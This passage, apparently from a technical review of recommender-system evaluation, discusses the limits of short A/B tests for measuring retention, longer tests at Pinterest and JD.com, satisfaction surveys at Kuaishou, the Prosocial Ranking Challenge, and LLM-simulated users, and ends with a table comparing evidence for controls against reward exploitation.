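| Bing made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In the first case, a one-week test would probably have favoured the feed with more clickbait. The experts think published examples exaggerate how common such reversals are, because surprising results are more interesting. The evidence that reversals are rare is also selective. Platforms tend to stop tests early when a change looks bad, so their long tests mostly cover changes that looked good from the start.

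Short tests are especially weak at measuring retention, which is whether people keep using a service. On social media, a ranking change's effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches its final level along an exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%. OneRec-V2 reports gains of 0.069% and 0.034% in LT7, a seven-day retention measure, in its main test, but these are weak evidence about retention over several months. Short tests also include too many heavy users and can miss people who don't open the app during the test.

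Some recent tests of recommenders have lasted longer:

- *GenRec*'s live test ran for a month, with 10% of traffic in each group. Clicks rose by 9.5% with reinforcement learning and 8.5% without it, and transactions by 8.7% and 7.3%. Rarely shown products gained exposure, unlike the new videos in OneRec-V2's no-cache test.
- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users per group. The new model learned from whether users returned to items. Clicks on return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gains were larger over seven days than on the same day.
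- *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes filters that remove outdated items. The team switched them off for one group of users for two months. Users with the filters dismissed fewer items and engaged more. Few users reported outdated items themselves, so the team also rated samples of recommendations every week for four weeks.

Returning to an item is probably better evidence of value than a first click, but Pinterest's model was trained on return visits, so an increase in them partly measures how well the model learned its training target. The ratings of outdated items have the advantage of not depending on clicks.

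Another approach uses short-term behaviour that has predicted long-term outcomes. According to *GenPage* (2026), Netflix uses A/B tests to tune a reward system towards long-term satisfaction, then trains its home-page recommender on that reward. The reward is higher for a series watched in one night than for ten minutes of a film, and it is negative for a title the user abandons.

The link between a short-term measure and a long-term outcome can break once a system optimises for the short-term measure. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where engagement after seven days has predicted engagement after 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, seven-day engagement can rise while 60-day engagement does not. A policy could learn a similar shortcut by itself, so developers would need to check the link again after training.

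### Asking users, real and simulated

Surveys can detect a difference between what people do and what they value, which engagement measures alone cannot do. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) notes that surveys also provide information about readers who rarely click. It finds almost no published research on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time.

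*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at Kuaishou of EASQ, a method that trains a ranking model partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users could choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The test ran for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the platform. The satisfaction measure rose by 0.929% in one part and 0.531% in the other, while the dissatisfaction measure fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Time in the app also rose, by 0.401% and 0.344%.

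Kuaishou showed the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions got a click, so the answers cover at most one in 10,000 views. The question appeared only after a user had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it would miss most people who abandon clickbait after a few seconds. The model also trained on answers to the same question, so the test shows that it learned to improve those answers. A different question, asked a day or a week later, would be a more independent check.

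*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce polarisation. The researchers surveyed participants at the start, before the election and before the inauguration, and put one question in their feeds each week.

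Across the five alternatives, hostility between supporters of different parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported more negative experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. Engagement data alone would have shown only the small changes in time spent.

Keeping people answering was also hard. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. The participants used these sites on desktop computers, and none of the alternatives was a generative recommender trained on user feedback. The study is useful here mainly as a design that developers could copy.

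Simulated users are cheaper and can react to items that no real user has seen. In *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the user and writes a rating and a short review of each recommended product. The recommender then revises its suggestion and learns from both versions. This method, VerRec, reached an HR@10 of 5.25% for phone products, compared with 4.77% for an earlier method. The recommender did worse with another user's feedback on the same product than with no feedback, so the personal content of the reviews mattered.

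But a simulated user is another learned predictor, and a policy could learn to exploit it. This simulator's ratings were off by 0.58 to 0.83 stars on average. The researchers compared it with two other simulators, but not with using the product's average rating as the prediction, even though the simulator's instructions include that average. They tested the final recommender on logged purchases and not with real users, so the study has the usual weakness of the hit rate.

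### The evidence for each control

The table lists tests of the main controls. Only the EASQ test included a survey of users' satisfaction during live use, and it tested a ranking model, not a generative recommender.

| Control | Data | Length | Outcome | Was user benefit measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting of logged choices, Chidambaram and colleagues | MovieLens, Amazon Books and Netflix logs | No live test | Held-out choices | Only through ratings on the public datasets |
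| Uncertainty penalty and new reward estimate, ROLeR | Four datasets, including KuaiRec | Simulated sessions | Recorded or estimated feedback | No |
| Weighting by the policy's confidence (UGR), Fan and colleagues | Amazon and Yelp reviews | No live test | Held-out choices | No |
| Selective use of the reward (AdaGRPO), Xu and colleagues | Live JD.com traffic | 24 to 31 March | Clicks, time spent, range of categories | No |
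| Gated reward, *GenRec* | JD.com home page, 10% of traffic per group | One month | Clicks, transactions | No |
| Geometric mean of rewards and averaged reward models, *OneTrans-GSR* | Live ByteDance shopping traffic | One week, plus 14 days for repurchases | Sales, advertiser value, repurchases | Indirectly, through repurchases |
| Observed watch time, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | 5% of Kuaishou traffic | One week | Time in app, retention, interactions | No |
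| The same model with caching disabled | 1% of Kuaishou traffic | Not stated | The same except retention, plus new videos and cluster density | No |
| Behaviour labels as an input, Tang and colleagues | Live JD.com traffic | Five to eight days | Clicks, purchases | No |
| Training on satisfaction answers (EASQ), Li and colleagues | 5.1% of Kuaishou traffic | Seven days | Time in app, retention, interactions, survey answers | Yes, with one question |
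| Feedback from simulated users (VerRec), Chen and colleagues | Amazon reviews | No live test | Held-out choices | No |
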